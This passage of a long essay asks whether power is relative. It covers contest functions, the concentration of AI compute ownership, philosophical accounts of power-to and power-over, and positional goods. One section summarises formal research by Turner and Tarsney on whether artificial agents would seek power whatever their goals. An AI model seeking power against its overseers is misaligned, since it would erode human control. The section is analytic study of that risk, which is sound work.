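These two ways of measuring what is left over give different results when countries grow. If both countries double their GDP and their populations stay the same, Beckley's product quadruples for each, and the first is still ten times as strong. But the surpluses rise to $1.92 trillion and $1.2 trillion, and the ratio falls to 1.6 to 1. Equal growth helps the poorer country on the surplus measure because it was spending most of its income on survival. By the same arithmetic, if the recipients in the running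 example had needed 9.5 of their first 10 units to live on, and needed no more later, their spare capacity would have grown 181-fold while the controllers' grew only about a hundredfold. Assuming that their needs stayed fixed is generous, because people who are ten times richer usually face higher rent and food costs.

*Prediction, Proxies, and Power* (Carroll and Kenkel 2019) is the harshest test of the index. Researchers who study a dispute between two states usually divide one side's score by the sum of both scores to get that side's share of their combined strength. Carroll and Kenkel found this capability ratio "barely better than random guessing" at predicting how military disputes end. They then used machine learning to predict the outcomes from the same data, letting each of the six resources count separately instead of averaging them. The resulting Dispute Outcome Expectations score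 estimates the probability that one country would beat another if they fought. They report that it predicts outcomes an order of magnitude better than the ratio.

Ten times a very small improvement on guessing may still be modest. But the same six resources predicted much better when Carroll and Kenkel combined them differently, so the ratio's failure doesn't come only from counting the wrong things. The ratio may also fail partly because countries that would obviously lose tend to give way before anyone mobilises, so the disputes on record leave out many of the cases in which relative strength mattered most.

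Relative strength also has only a small effect on who starts a confrontation, according to *The Balance of Power and War*, which analyzes pairs of countries from 1816 to 2014 and allows for distance, shared borders and great-power status. It estimates that a country with twice the index score of another has about 6% higher odds of starting a confrontation with it than an equal would, and a country with ten times the score has about 21% higher odds. A shared border multiplies the odds by about 23. In a second calculation that doesn't distinguish who started the confrontation, more unequal pairs fight less, though the author says he doesn't really know why. In both calculations, relative strength barely changes the predicted chance of conflict.

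### From capacity to the chance of winning

Read as a chance of winning, the capability ratio is the simplest of the contest functions. If one side brings a capacity of x and the other brings y, the ratio form gives the first side a chance of

x / (x + y)

The difference form looks only at the gap between them:

1 / (1 + exp(k(y − x)))

Here exp is the exponential function, and k sets how much each unit of excess matters. If k is 0, capacity makes no difference and each side has a 50% chance. If k is very large, the stronger side nearly always wins. Both formulas give equal sides an even chance and leave out any advantage from defending.

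If the weaker side has 1 and the stronger has 2, the ratio form gives the weaker side a chance of 1/3, or 33%. With k = 1, the difference form gives it 1/(1 + e), or 27%. The table shows what happens to those chances when the two sides grow.

| | Weaker side | Stronger side | Weaker side's chance, ratio form | Weaker side's chance, difference form |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 2 | 33% | 27% |
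| Both double | 2 | 4 | 33% | 12% |
| Both double again | 4 | 8 | 33% | 2% |
| Both gain 1 | 2 | 3 | 40% | 27% |
| Weaker side grows 150%, stronger 100% | 2.5 | 4 | 38% | 18% |

In the ratio form, only the two sides' shares matter, so equal percentage growth changes nothing. In the difference form, only the gap between them matters, and doubling both sides' capacity doubles the gap. The weaker side then has less than half its old chance of winning, despite having twice its old capacity. In the last row, the weaker side grows by a larger percentage than its rival and still loses ground under the difference form. Equal growth can therefore leave the weaker side's chances unchanged, improve them or worsen them, depending on whether the growth was equal in percentages or in units and on which formula fits the contest.

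In the ratio form, an unarmed side also always loses to an armed one. In the difference form, a side with 0 arms still beats a side with 1 27% of the time, so disarming first is less risky.

Hobbes's definition of 1640 resembles the difference form, but his later remark about the numbers needed for security fits the ratio form better. The difference form gives ten men facing 20 the same chance as 990 men facing 1,000, whatever k is. The ratio form gives them 33% and 49.7%, which is closer to what most people would bet.

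That comparison suggests that k should change as armies grow. If k is inversely proportional to the total, so that k = c/(x + y) for some constant c, the exponent becomes c(y − x)/(x + y). It then depends only on shares, and doubling both sides has no effect. Equal percentage growth therefore hurts the weaker side only if k falls more slowly than this as the contest grows. A race between two search programs might be such a case, if a fixed number of extra guesses is enough to find the answer first, but in some races it may not be.

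A third approach estimates states' abilities from the outcomes of their conflicts. *Modeling "Effectiveness" in International Relations* does this for wars and disputes with a Bradley–Terry model, in which the odds that one side beats another equal the ratio of their abilities. If country A beats B three times out of four, the odds are 3 to 1. If B beats C two times out of three, the odds are 2 to 1. A should then beat C at odds of 6 to 1, even if they have never fought.

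The method doesn't need to assume that steel or soldiers make a country strong. But multiplying every country's ability by ten leaves the odds unchanged, so the results can't show whether every country has become ten times stronger. The difference form of the contest function becomes the ratio form when k is 1 and each side's capacity is replaced by its logarithm. The two forms therefore differ in whether strength in a fight rises in proportion to resources or more slowly.

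### Who holds the computing power

Companies train and run AI systems on specialised chips, which analysts have begun to count much as Singer and his colleagues counted steel. They usually count in H100-equivalents, which compare each chip's performance with that of the H100, a widely used processor made by the American company Nvidia. According to the *AI Index Report 2026*, from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, the world's AI computing capacity has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022 and has reached 17.1 million H100-equivalents.

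The research organisation Epoch AI estimates that five American companies, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, owned 71% of the total at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google alone held about 25%, according to an Epoch estimate that Stephen Morris reported in the *Financial Times*. If the total kept growing at 3.3 times a year, the five companies' computing power grew about ninefold over that period, while everybody else's grew about sixfold and their share fell from 37% to 29%. With the total growing at that rate, an owner who doubled their stock of chips every year for three years would have eight times as many chips, but a 10% share would shrink to 2.2%.

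The figures by country vary with the method of counting.

| What analysts counted | Date | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance of known chip clusters, by location | May 2025 | about 75% | 15% |
| Computing power of leading AI chips, by nationality of the owner | End of 2025 | not given | just over 5% |
| The same ownership data, by electric power | Not given | not given | about 11% |

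The 15% comes from Epoch AI's data on large computing sites, which cover only about 10 to 20% of the world's cluster performance, according to the website *US vs China*. The 5% comes from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer*, which adds that China's share has been falling and that each of the largest American owners has more computing power than all Chinese companies combined. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* gets 11% from the same ownership data by measuring in gigawatts. The figure is probably higher because Chinese-owned chips do less computing per watt.

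The ownership figures are estimates as well. Nvidia has disclosed that its four or five largest customers provided about half of its data-centre revenue. Epoch AI used analysts' figures to divide that half among the companies, then adjusted the result to fit what each had spent on equipment. Ownership of smuggled chips is even harder to estimate. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that trade data are consistent with smugglers having taken more than $3 billion worth of chips into China through Malaysia. It also projects that the Chinese company Huawei will make less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026.

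A company's share of computing power depends on whether one counts the chips it owns or the chips it uses. OpenAI and Anthropic, two leading AI developers, get almost all of their computing power from other companies, OpenAI mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic from Google and Amazon. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* notes that Google's chips serve its own AI laboratory, its other businesses and outside customers. Meta rents some capacity from others. Epoch AI tentatively estimates that OpenAI used 10 to 15% of the world's working supply at the end of 2025, and that the five best-funded developers together probably used less than half. OpenAI would therefore rank among the largest in a table of users but have almost nothing in a table of owners. Which table matters depends on whether an owner could and would cut off a customer, and that depends on contracts, courts and whether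 the customer could rent elsewhere.

The share also depends on who counts as a rival. Chinese companies' 5% is about a sixth of what they and Google hold together, but about 7% of what they and all five large American owners hold. Nobody knows in advance which of these contests would take place, or whether American companies that compete for the same customers would act together.

Shares of computing power also do not closely track the quality of the systems built with it. *US vs China* reports that the clusters known in March 2025 held 850,000 H100-equivalents in the United States and 110,000 in China, a ratio of nearly eight to one. It also reports that a year later the best American and Chinese models were only 2.7 percentage points apart in performance, down from at least 17.5 points in early 2023. A small performance gap can still decide who wins a contract, and a country with eight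 times the chips can run many more copies of its models. But the eight-to-one ratio was a poor forecast of how good each side's best model would be, much as the capability ratio was for disputes.

Some of those best placed to affect AI computing own hardly any of it. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip, according to Stanford HAI, but it isn't among the large owners of AI computing. If TSMC stopped deliveries, the owners would keep the chips they have, and their shares would stay roughly the same. But none of them could add much computing until TSMC resumed or another company learned to make the chips.

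## Power to act and power over others, 1972 to 2025

Dahl, Lukes and most of their critics were arguing about power over other people. Some philosophers think this is the wrong place to start, because a person can have the power to do something without having power over anybody. If they are right, power is primarily an ability, and one person's ability need not depend on how much ability others have.

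The political theorist Hanna Pitkin distinguished power-to from power-over in 1972. Power-to may involve other people, as when a minister calls an election, but it does not have to. The British political theorist Peter Morriss treated ability as the basic idea in a 1987 book, revised in 2002. Abizadeh quotes his description of power as a capacity "to effect outcomes".

Parietti argues that power-to is the more basic concept. Dahl defines A's power over B by what A can get B to do, and "can" already means "has the power to". Power over a person is therefore always a power to do something, such as evict a tenant or dismiss a clerk. Lukes came to accept this in 2005, although he was still more interested in power over people.

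Suppose a woman walks to market across a bridge over a river too wide to swim. A keeper has the only key to the bridge's gate, which he usually leaves open. She has the power to cross, and he has power over her because he can stop her. She doesn't need to be stronger than the keeper to cross while the gate is open, and he can lock it even if she is richer. If he inherits a fortune but leaves the gate open as often as before, her journey is no harder.

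Her ability is therefore not comparative, but somebody else can take it away. Morriss's terms "ability" and "ableness", which Pamela Pansardi describes in the notes to *Power to and power over* (2012), fit this situation. A person's ability is what she could do if certain conditions held, and her ableness is only what she can do in the conditions that actually hold. When the keeper locks the gate, the walker still has the ability to cross but no longer the ableness.

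### Whether the two are one concept

Pansardi denied that power-to and power-over are separate concepts. She argued that power-to also depends on social relations, so both terms describe aspects of the same kind of social fact. In a passage quoted in *Conversation analysis and power*, she wrote that both consist in changing someone else's incentives and obtaining an outcome, even one that a person can achieve by herself. Even when the walker crosses alone, the crossing depends on the keeper leaving the gate open.

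Part of Pansardi's case concerns the difference between power and luck, which the political theorist Brian Barry had emphasised. Luck is the chance of getting what you want without trying. Keith Dowding, who adopted the distinction, defined power as the chance of getting what you want if you act, whatever other people prefer. Suppose the keeper would lock the gate in a quarter of the moods he might be in. The walker's power to cross is then 75%, even if he is in a good mood today and she crosses. Pansardi concluded that if other people's preferences matter in this way, having power over an outcome amounts to having social power.

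Morriss replied that Pansardi had made a substantive point, not a conceptual one. People do depend on one another to get and keep their abilities, but this doesn't change the concept of an ability. Pansardi answered that the relational reading better fits how social and political theorists use the word. Both can be right about the walker: she has an ability, as Morriss says, and in a world with gatekeepers it depends on other people, as Pansardi says. Neither position implies that the walker needs more of anything than the gatekeeper has.

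If the walker buys a boat, her chance of getting across rises to 100% whatever the keeper's mood, unless he can stop boats too. If everyone in the village buys one, the keeper loses his power over all of them, and each villager gains power to reach the market without having to get ahead of the others. A general rise in wealth can reduce one person's power over many others by giving them another way to get what they need.

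Abizadeh accommodates both sides by expanding the definition. In his analysis, a person's social power has four variables: the person, the outcomes she can bring about, the people who help her and the people who resist her. All four are set within a given social structure, and there may be no helpers or no resisters. Three versions of the walk show the difference this makes.

If the gate is open and the keeper is asleep, nobody helps or resists the traveller. If a ferryman rows her across, she has power with his assistance, which depends on his willingness rather than his wealth. If the keeper locks the gate and she tries to force it, she needs power despite resistance. She may get through today but fail tomorrow with the same strength if the keeper fits a stronger gate overnight. Comparison matters only in this last case, and the comparison is between her strength and the gate's, which may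 be the only strong thing the keeper owns.

Abizadeh lists three forms of power with others: joint intentional action, strategic coordination and non-strategic coordination. Villagers who agree to build a second bridge are acting jointly. People who keep a path clear of brambles just by walking on it are coordinating non-strategically, since they need not think about each other. He also holds that power with some people can be the basis of power over others, and vice versa. The keeper's lock, for example, may give little power over others unless the constable will arrest people who break it.

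The keeper might even benefit without doing anything. If villagers bring him eggs because they fear he might lock the gate, it isn't obvious that he has exercised power. Abizadeh (2025), in *Elicitory Structural Power and Agential Power*, takes up the thesis that people can have power through the structure they live in, and acknowledges that it conflicts with a strong intuition that power works only through what people intentionally do. Barry thought that getting what you want without intervening is no evidence of your power. But the eggs arrive only because the keeper has the key, so calling him merely lucky seems incomplete.

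### Power as the possibility of meeting one's goals

The social psychologist Felicia Pratto went further than Morriss and argued that power has an absolute standard. *On power and empowerment* (Pratto, 2015) reports that most researchers in her field treat power as a relation, often as dependence. On the dependence view, one person has power over another if the second needs something that only the first can provide. Pratto objects that this describes where somebody stands with particular people, but not how powerful she is.

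She asks whether she has more power than Montezuma, the Aztec ruler. He had far more gold and authority and could hire an army, but she can fly in aeroplanes and listen to Mozart. Relational theories can't compare the two because they never had a relationship. Relations between people also don't explain why she can fly and he couldn't. She can fly simply because she was born after somebody invented the aeroplane.

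Her other puzzle is about total dependence. A baby can't leave the person who feeds it, so by the dependence theory it has no power. But if that person is fully committed to the baby, the baby's needs come first, and in a relationship of domination the party whose goals come first is the powerful one. Dependence is therefore a poor guide to how well someone will fare unless we also know what the stronger party wants. The recipients in the running example might be in the baby's position or in the egg-givers', and we can't tell which from the figures of 100 and 10,000. Whether the recipients could get their income from anyone else matters more.

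Pratto proposes that people are empowered when their goals can be fulfilled, which depends on both their own capacities and what their surroundings allow. A skilled stonemason can't build a wall without stones. If the stones are too heavy, he can become stronger or break them up. If someone steals them, Pratto calls that destructive power, her term for whatever prevents a person from fulfilling a goal. Since the most basic goal of living things is to stay alive, she concludes that power should be measured by well-being, regardless of how others are doing. She cites an estimate that 805 million people were chronically undernourished in 2014. If they all got enough to eat, they would all have more power in her sense, even if the rich had become richer still.

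If power is defined as the ability to fulfil one's goals, a prisoner who no longer wants to leave counts as more powerful than one who still hopes to, though neither can open the door. Pratto can partly answer this objection by pointing to needs such as food, which remain when people stop hoping to meet them.

Her absolute standard also allows for more rivalry than it first seems to. She counts other people as part of a person's surroundings, so the walker's power falls when the keeper locks the gate. She notes that the Aztecs' gold endangered them because of what the Spanish conquerors were willing to do to get it. By her measure, Montezuma's power to stay alive depended partly on how well armed the Spaniards were. Whether a person can meet her standard may therefore depend on how strong other people are.

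### Power as position

Egil Diau of National Taiwan University takes the opposite view in his preprint *Power as Relative Position*, which defines power as a place within a network of dependencies, available options and possible substitutes. For example, a small primate can gain leverage over larger ones through allies, or by controlling something they all need. Diau also considers power absent from a group whose members all have equal positions, and he expects endless disputes there because nobody can settle them. This resembles Hobbes's early view that equal powers cancel out. By Diau's definition, two villages with a bridge each would have no power, however much trade their bridges brought them.

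Diau supports the definition by observing that perfect equality is very rare, but coats are also unequally distributed, and they are not a relative good. His list of what makes up a position is less comparative than the word "position" suggests. If everyone gains options and substitutes, as the villagers did when they bought boats, everyone depends less on everyone else.

He then states five lemmas, with an example for each instead of a proof: advantages reinforce themselves, systems converge on a few dominant positions, power ends up exponentially distributed, local disruptions don't change the overall imbalance, and challengers can't match those on top even by combining. These would be bad for recipients if they were always true, but they don't follow from the definition. Defining power as a position doesn't tell us whether people in good positions will improve them. A rule that taxed the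 leader and gave the money to everyone else would make positions more equal but just as relative.

The lemma about distribution has a further problem. Diau illustrates it with Pareto's finding that a small minority holds most wealth, but Pareto distributions are not exponential. About one person in 22,000 has more than ten times the average in an exponential distribution, compared with one in 400 in a Pareto distribution with an exponent of 2. The last lemma does not always hold, because whether the weak can combine successfully depends on the numbers. It fails in the valley with the canals, where the 99 ordinary households could together outweigh the one that controlled the water, but holds in the running example, where the recipients together have 100 against 10,000.

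### Measures for artificial agents

Researchers who worry about what advanced AI systems might do want to know whether an artificial agent, a system that acts to achieve goals, would tend to seek power whatever its goals were. To study this mathematically, they have needed a precise definition of power. In 2021 Alexander Turner and colleagues proposed measuring an agent's power in a given situation by averaging how well it could achieve each of many possible goals from there.

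In a simplified version with a single move, suppose an agent gives each place it could end up a random value between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely, and goes to the best place it can reach. If it can reach only one place, it gets 1/2 on average. With two places it gets 2/3, with three it gets 3/4, and with n it gets n/(n + 1). If there are two places on the far side of the walker's bridge and one on her own, her power is 3/4 when the gate is open and 1/2 when it is locked. If the keeper locks it on half of all days, her average is 5/8. Her power depends on what the keeper does with the gate, not on his wealth.

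Tarsney's *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) needs fewer assumptions about goals. He describes a situation by the set of "lotteries" an agent can choose from, where a lottery is a list of outcomes with the probability of each. He then ranks situations in four ways.

| Ordering | One situation gives more power than another if | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Inclusion | it offers every lottery the other offers, and more | The gate opens, and the walker can still stay at home |
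| Interiority | it extends the other's choices in every direction | She reaches any place she picks with a chance of 80% instead of 50% |
| Permuted inclusion | it would include the other if we swapped some outcomes' labels | She can reach three distant towns instead of two nearby ones |
| Permuted interiority | it would extend the other in every direction after such a swap | She goes from modest control over one set of results to much greater control over another |

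Tarsney proves that an agent with almost any goals would choose a situation that is better by interiority. His results for the other three criteria are weaker. An agent with randomly chosen goals is more likely than not to prefer a situation that is better by inclusion or permuted interiority, but for permuted inclusion he shows only that the agent is at least as likely as not to prefer it.

He also proves that no such ranking can cover every pair of situations. Suppose there are three possible outcomes. In the first situation, an agent can rule out any one of them, leaving the other two with a chance of 1/2 each. In the second, it can raise the chance of any one to 3/5, leaving the other two with 1/5 each. An agent that wants only to avoid one particular outcome is certain to succeed in the first situation but has a 4/5 chance in the second. An agent that wants only one particular outcome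 has a 1/2 chance of getting it in the first and a 3/5 chance in the second. We can't say which situation gives more power without knowing something about the agent's goals. Turner's average can compare any two situations, but only because it assumes how likely each goal is.

All these rankings compare one agent's possible situations with each other, so none requires a rival. Tarsney gives the example of friends ordering a pizza. They all like mushrooms and green peppers, but each is so meek that if anyone proposed other toppings, the rest would agree. Each therefore has what he calls absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. They can all have it at once because none of them uses it against the others' wishes. Where people want different things and won't defer, he thinks power must be at least partly rivalrous, because I can get my way only if you can't prevent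 it. He leaves the formal study of this to others.

Suppose that in a game with several players, each player's power is the best average result she could get, given how the others are playing. Her power is then at least as high as the average result she actually gets. In a constant-sum game, the players' actual results add up to a fixed total, so their powers add up to at least that total. The two sums are equal only in a Nash equilibrium, where no player could do better by changing only her own play.

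Suppose a walker wants to cross one of two bridges, and a keeper can lock only one of them a day. The walker scores 1 if she gets across, and the keeper scores 1 if she doesn't. If she always takes the north bridge and he always locks the south one, she can score 1, and he could also score 1 by locking the north bridge instead. Their powers, meaning the most each could expect to score given what the other does, add up to 2, although only one of them can win. If both choose at random, neither can expect more than 1/2 whatever they do, and their powers add up to 1. So even in a pure conflict, measured power has a fixed total only when both sides play well, and the total is higher when they play badly. The same result holds on average over many goals only if we assume that the players' goals are opposed every time, and it depends mostly on that assumption.

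### Which powers are comparative

Few of the powers in the bridge cases consist in having more than somebody else, so few are comparative by definition.

| Kind of power | The bridge | Comparative by definition? |
|---|---|---|
| Power-to | The walker can cross | No |
| Power-over | The keeper can stop her | No, though it requires another person |
| Power with assistance | A ferryman will row her | No |
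| Power despite resistance | She can force the locked gate | No, but it depends on how strong the resistance is |
| Excess, share or rank | She is stronger than the keeper | Yes |

Power-over is relational, but it need not be comparative. If the walker owns a boat-hook that could bar the keeper's front door, each has power over the other, and either could gain more without the other losing any. The growth claim is therefore not true of power-over in general. It is closest to true of power despite resistance, when everyone's means of resisting grow as fast as everyone's means of overcoming resistance.

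A power to do something can be comparative even if nobody resists, when the outcome itself is a rank. Having the power to win a race, be the richest person in the village or have the final say means being able to do what others then can't. Villagers can't all acquire the power to get to the market first, even if they can all acquire the power to get there.

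## Goods that growth cannot supply, 1976 to 2025

Better roads would get every villager to the market sooner, but they would not help more villagers get there first. In *Social Limits to Growth* (1976), the British economist Fred Hirsch thought that as countries grow richer, more of what people want is like being first, and he called such things positional goods. Later writers kept his term but changed its meaning, and several give power as a leading example. Whether power is a good example depends on the definition and on the kind of power.

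### The material and the positional economy

Hirsch divided the economy into two parts. The material economy produces goods such as shoes, whose output per hour of work can keep rising, and services that machines can take over without making them worse. The positional economy covers goods, jobs and social relationships that are "scarce in some absolute or socially imposed sense", or that get worse as more people use them. Shoes are also scarce in that people have to pay for them, but there will probably be more of them in ten years.

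Hirsch never gave a short definition of a positional good, so Tyssedal (2025), in *What is a positional good?*, pieced one together from his arguments and examples. Old Masters and natural landscapes have what Hirsch called physical scarcity, because nobody can make more of them. Status symbols have direct social scarcity, because people enjoy them for being rare. An undiscovered holiday spot has incidental social scarcity, because visitors like it for what it is, but it stops being undiscovered once enough of them arrive. Hirsch treated leadership in a similar way, since he thought people enjoy command less when they have to share it.

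When more people want such a good than can have it, one possible result is crowding. Hirsch's example was the suburb, where families move to be near the countryside. When another suburb goes up beyond theirs, they have more neighbours and are no longer close to the countryside.

When property rights or planning rules limit access to a good, such as land for leisure, it goes to the highest bidder. Suppose the ten richest of a hundred families buy the ten plots beside a lake. If every family's income doubles, the same ten will probably buy them at about twice the price. Even if all hundred had equal incomes, ninety would have no plot.

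Hirsch described how screening for leadership jobs gets longer. Employers with too many candidates ask for more education, so people study longer to get jobs that their parents got with less. If 100 people compete for ten posts and each studies for an extra year, they add 100 years of study in total and there are still ten posts, although they may learn something useful.

In the auction and the screening, what a person gets depends on her rank in some other good, such as income or education. Tyssedal thinks this is probably why Hirsch chose the word "positional".

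Hirsch called this competition a zero-sum game, which Tyssedal accepts only as a rough description. Tyssedal reads Hirsch's positional goods as scarce goods whose supply is fixed or nearly fixed, at least for some years and if quality is to be maintained. If planners can allow an eleventh plot by the lake without spoiling it, one more family gains and nobody loses a plot. The competition can also leave people worse off in total, as with the hundred students, and this waste was Hirsch's main complaint.

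He expected positional goods to matter more once growth had provided most people with food, clothing and housing. Quarrels over who gets what, which growth had quietened, would then return and "displace Smithian harmony by Hobbesian strife".

### Later definitions

The American economist Robert Frank calls a good positional if its value depends relatively heavily on how it compares with others of the same kind. If every job applicant spends three times as much on a suit, none stands out more than before. Frank is interested in this wasted spending, which doesn't require a fixed supply, since tailors can make more suits. His positional goods overlap with Hirsch's at the top of a ranking, because only one suit can be the best. Access to the sea is positional for Hirsch because the amount of coast is fixed, but it need not be for Frank, since a swimmer can enjoy the water without comparing it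 with anything.

Most philosophers use the definition of a positional good that Harry Brighouse and Adam Swift gave in 2006. A good is positional if its absolute value to the person who has it depends on her place in the distribution of that good. Their main examples are education, legal representation and the means of influence in democratic politics. They add health because, although people value it mostly for its own sake, it also gives them an advantage in competing for jobs.

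Tyssedal thinks Hirsch's idea is the more basic one. Rank in education matters to job-seekers because good jobs are few, so the fixed supply of jobs explains why education is positional in Brighouse and Swift's sense. He admits that legal representation fits this explanation less well. Courts don't have a limited stock of favourable judgments, although a lawsuit that goes to judgment usually disappoints at least one side.

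In *Positional Goods and Asymmetric Development*, the economist Ugo Pagano calls a good positional if one person can have a positive amount of it only when somebody else has a negative amount. He built this definition around power and status, and it excludes landscapes because people could in principle share them equally. If Robinson Crusoe eats a coconut, Friday gets none of it, so the coconut is a private good. If Robinson keeps a signal fire burning, both may benefit, so the fire is a public good. Power is positional because when Robinson gives orders, Friday has to take them, which Pagano counts as a plus for one and a minus for the other. Robinson could not have had power before Friday arrived.

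Pagano concluded that people put too much into positional goods because they ignore what others lose, just as economists expect them to produce too little of a public good because they ignore what others gain. Suppose Robinson must spend five days building a stockade to command Friday. Commanding Friday is worth ten days' work to Robinson, and Friday would give eight days' work to stay free. If Robinson builds the stockade, he gains five days and Friday loses eight. Friday may then spend days on a stockade of his own. National security can be both a public good and a positional good, since everybody in a country shares it but it may make people in a rival country less secure. Pagano thinks this is why countries spend too much on it.

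Pagano also argued that the link between wealth and power has changed direction. In agrarian societies, birth determined power and status, which in turn determined who could get wealth and education. In industrial societies, people use wealth and education to get power and status. This gives them a reason to keep accumulating after they have enough to live on, because an advantage lasts only until others catch up. Pagano concedes that this account may be too schematic, but it closely resembles Hobbes's account of restless desire, except that people accumulate savings instead of armed men.

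Pagano counts each order as a plus for the person who gives it and a minus for the person who takes it. The total is zero whether there is one order or a million, so a zero total doesn't mean that the amount of power is fixed. Adding the signs also hides power that runs both ways. If two neighbours can each flood the other's cellar, each has a plus and a minus, which gives the same total as two neighbours who can't.

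In *The Institutional Microeconomics of Positional Goods*, Vatiero deals with part of this problem by also adding up the amounts without their signs, which gives zero only if nobody supplies the good. His example is the Tuscan town of San Gimignano, where rich medieval families built about eighty towers to show off their power. A family with no tower, or a lower one, had a negative amount of the good. The positive and negative amounts always cancelled, but the competition still used up stone and labour. According to Vatiero, the families left a brick-wide gap between towers instead of sharing walls, to keep building expensive and shut out families who couldn't afford a whole tower.

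Vatiero distinguishes having a negative amount of power from disliking it, since a masochist might enjoy it. One person's gain in satisfaction from power is therefore another's loss only if we assume that everybody likes positive amounts and dislikes negative ones.

That assumption often fails for laws, which Pagano also treats as positional. If one ship has a right to be rescued, other ships have a duty to stay and help. But any captain may need rescuing one day, so all captains may prefer having both the right and the duty to having neither. Likewise, everyone may prefer to have a right not to be attacked, even though they must give up the liberty to attack others. Hobbes's subjects accept roughly this exchange when they agree to obey a sovereign.

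Cass distinguishes two sorts of positional good, mainly by whether growth can help those with less. A good is position-sensitive if its value happens to depend on rank, as with education as a route to a job. The less educated can gain without catching up if the economy produces more good jobs, or if a change of rules weakens the link between rank and reward. Employers could, for example, ignore qualifications that a job doesn't need. Cass also cites the philosopher Debra Satz's observation that in Sweden people can rise to high political office through the trade unions, while other countries tend to fill such posts with graduates of elite universities.

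A good is position-defined if it consists in holding a certain rank, such as first place in a race. Neither remedy works for these goods. Giving every runner a gold medal, for example, doesn't create more winners.

Some goods defined by position can still be available to everyone. Cass's main example is civic status, a person's rank as a citizen, where the rank worth having is that of an equal. One country may be far richer than another and give its people more extensive rights without making them any more equal in status, just as all the runners in a race can improve their times and finish in the same order. Growth can't supply equal citizenship, but a change in the law can help supply it to everybody at once.

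### Votes, office, money and force

The table applies these definitions to four kinds of power. Some entries follow the writers' own examples, such as Hirsch on leadership and Brighouse and Swift on political influence, and the others apply their ideas.

| | Hirsch: is the supply fixed or nearly fixed? | Frank: does its value depend heavily on comparison? | Pagano: must somebody else have a negative amount? | Brighouse and Swift: does its value depend on place in the distribution? | Cass: position-sensitive or position-defined? |
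|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Votes | Yes, because extra votes dilute the rest | Yes | Only for having more votes than others | Yes | Sensitive as a means to a policy, defined as a mark of equal citizenship |
| Office | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the holder can give orders | Yes, since the final say is worth nothing if everyone has it | Defined, if it means the final say |
| Money spent to influence policy | Not the money, but nearly so for officials' attention | Yes | Only where others want a different policy | Yes | Sensitive |
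| Ability to resist force | No | Partly, since a wall has to be compared with ladders and not with other walls | Not for a door lock, often for an army | Partly, since the attacker's strength matters more than rank | Sensitive |

Votes are positional goods under every definition except Pagano's, which excludes them when everyone has the same number. Giving every voter ten votes instead of one would change nothing. But extending the vote to people who had none gives them a share of power at the expense of existing voters, and changing the required majority can even raise everybody's chance of casting the deciding vote, as it did for the three partners who gave up unanimity. Cass adds that any inequality in votes seems worrying, whereas most people accept some inequality in wealth or education.

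A town has one mayor at a time, however rich it becomes, but rules can let more people hold the office over the years. If no one can be re-elected, a town has ten mayors in forty years with four-year terms and forty with one-year terms. In a town of 4,000 adults, forty mayors is still only one adult in a hundred.

For the other 99%, what a mayor can do to them probably matters more. Cass discusses the philosopher Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen's example of a boss with limited powers and an employee who could find work elsewhere. The boss still outranks the employee, but this does less harm. Rules limit the boss's powers, and growth may well produce other employers, much as buying boats freed the villagers from the bridge keeper.

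The attention bought by money spent to influence policy is more positional than the money itself. In the running example, suppose that controllers and recipients want opposite policies, that each side spends everything it has on lobbying, and that an official divides 22 hours a week between them in proportion to their spending. The recipients get two hours at the start but only 13 minutes some years later, when they are ten times richer. A rule giving each side equal time would give them 11 hours, and so would an effective spending limit of 10 on each side.

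Even here, growth helps the recipients somewhat, because part of what they need is absolute. With 10 they may have been unable to pay anyone to read the bill, and with 100 they might be able to. They could then make better use of a short meeting, if they still get one.

The ability to resist force is the least positional of the four by definition, though a person who lacks it may lose the most. Everybody could be safe from attack at the same time, so there is no fixed stock of safety to compete for. A person's safety depends on how much force particular opponents have and whether they would use it, more than on rank. The weakest of a hundred people is in no danger if the other 99 are peaceful, and even the second strongest is in great danger if the strongest attacks. Growth can therefore make everyone safer if it makes defence cheaper or attack less tempting, and less safe if it mostly arms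 the attackers, while rules can help only if somebody enforces them.

Power is thus a very good example of a positional good if it means having the final say, but a poor one if it means not being pushed around. Writers who call it the leading example usually mean having the final say, as Pagano does.

### Whether growth can enlarge what power is for

In *Priority and Position*, Freiman defends his objection to Brighouse and Swift, that growth can create more and better jobs, by comparing jobs with apples. The market has a limited number of apples on any given day, and a rich buyer can outbid a poor one, but nobody calls apples positional, because farmers can grow more. In his main example, Donna, who has a doctorate, beats Mary, who has a master's degree, to a research post. Donna finds a cure for cancer, gets a promotion, and hires Mary for a better job than the one they had competed for.

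Freiman calls a good positional in principle if growth can't possibly make it more valuable to those with less of it while their rank stays the same. If growth could do this, but too slowly or by too little to matter, the good is positional in practice.

He doesn't extend his objection to political power, which he calls "fixed sum". Printing more ballots doesn't create more power, and he thinks adding offices doesn't either. New offices take power from existing ones or, if they govern something nobody governed before, from citizens.

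Power does not seem to be entirely a relative good. As Parsons and Mann argued, a community can gain power to do things that none of its members could do before. If a town sets up an office that builds sewers and ends cholera, some householders may lose the freedom to dig cesspits where they like, but none of them had the power to end cholera. The town still has only one mayor, but more now depends on who holds the post.

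Votes, like degrees, are partly a means to other things. Suppose that 60 of a town's 100 voters want a swimming pool, 40 want a library, and the town can afford only one. The 60 get their pool. If growth doubles the budget, the town may build the library as well. The 40 would still lose any contest with the 60, but they would have their library. By Freiman's test, votes as a means to libraries are not positional in principle, though they may be in practice, because the 60 might prefer a second pool.

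Growth doesn't help the minority when a town must choose between two incompatible policies. If 60 people want to ban the sale of alcohol and 40 want to allow it, a larger budget won't satisfy both groups. The same is true of a dispute about who commands the police.

Freiman also thinks that rich societies give people more ways to gain standing, because they have more clubs, leagues and associations in which somebody can excel. They presumably also have more chairs and treasurers. Growth can therefore supply a good deal more office to people who want the pleasure of leading, but not to people who want office in order to change their taxes, since club officers have no say over those.

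So whether growth makes up for the recipients' smaller share depends on how much they want things that money can buy and how much they want a say in how the controllers use AI. If Hirsch was right that people turn to positional goods once growth has met their other needs, a say in its use will account for more of what the recipients still want as they grow richer.

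## Security between rivals, 1978 to 2026

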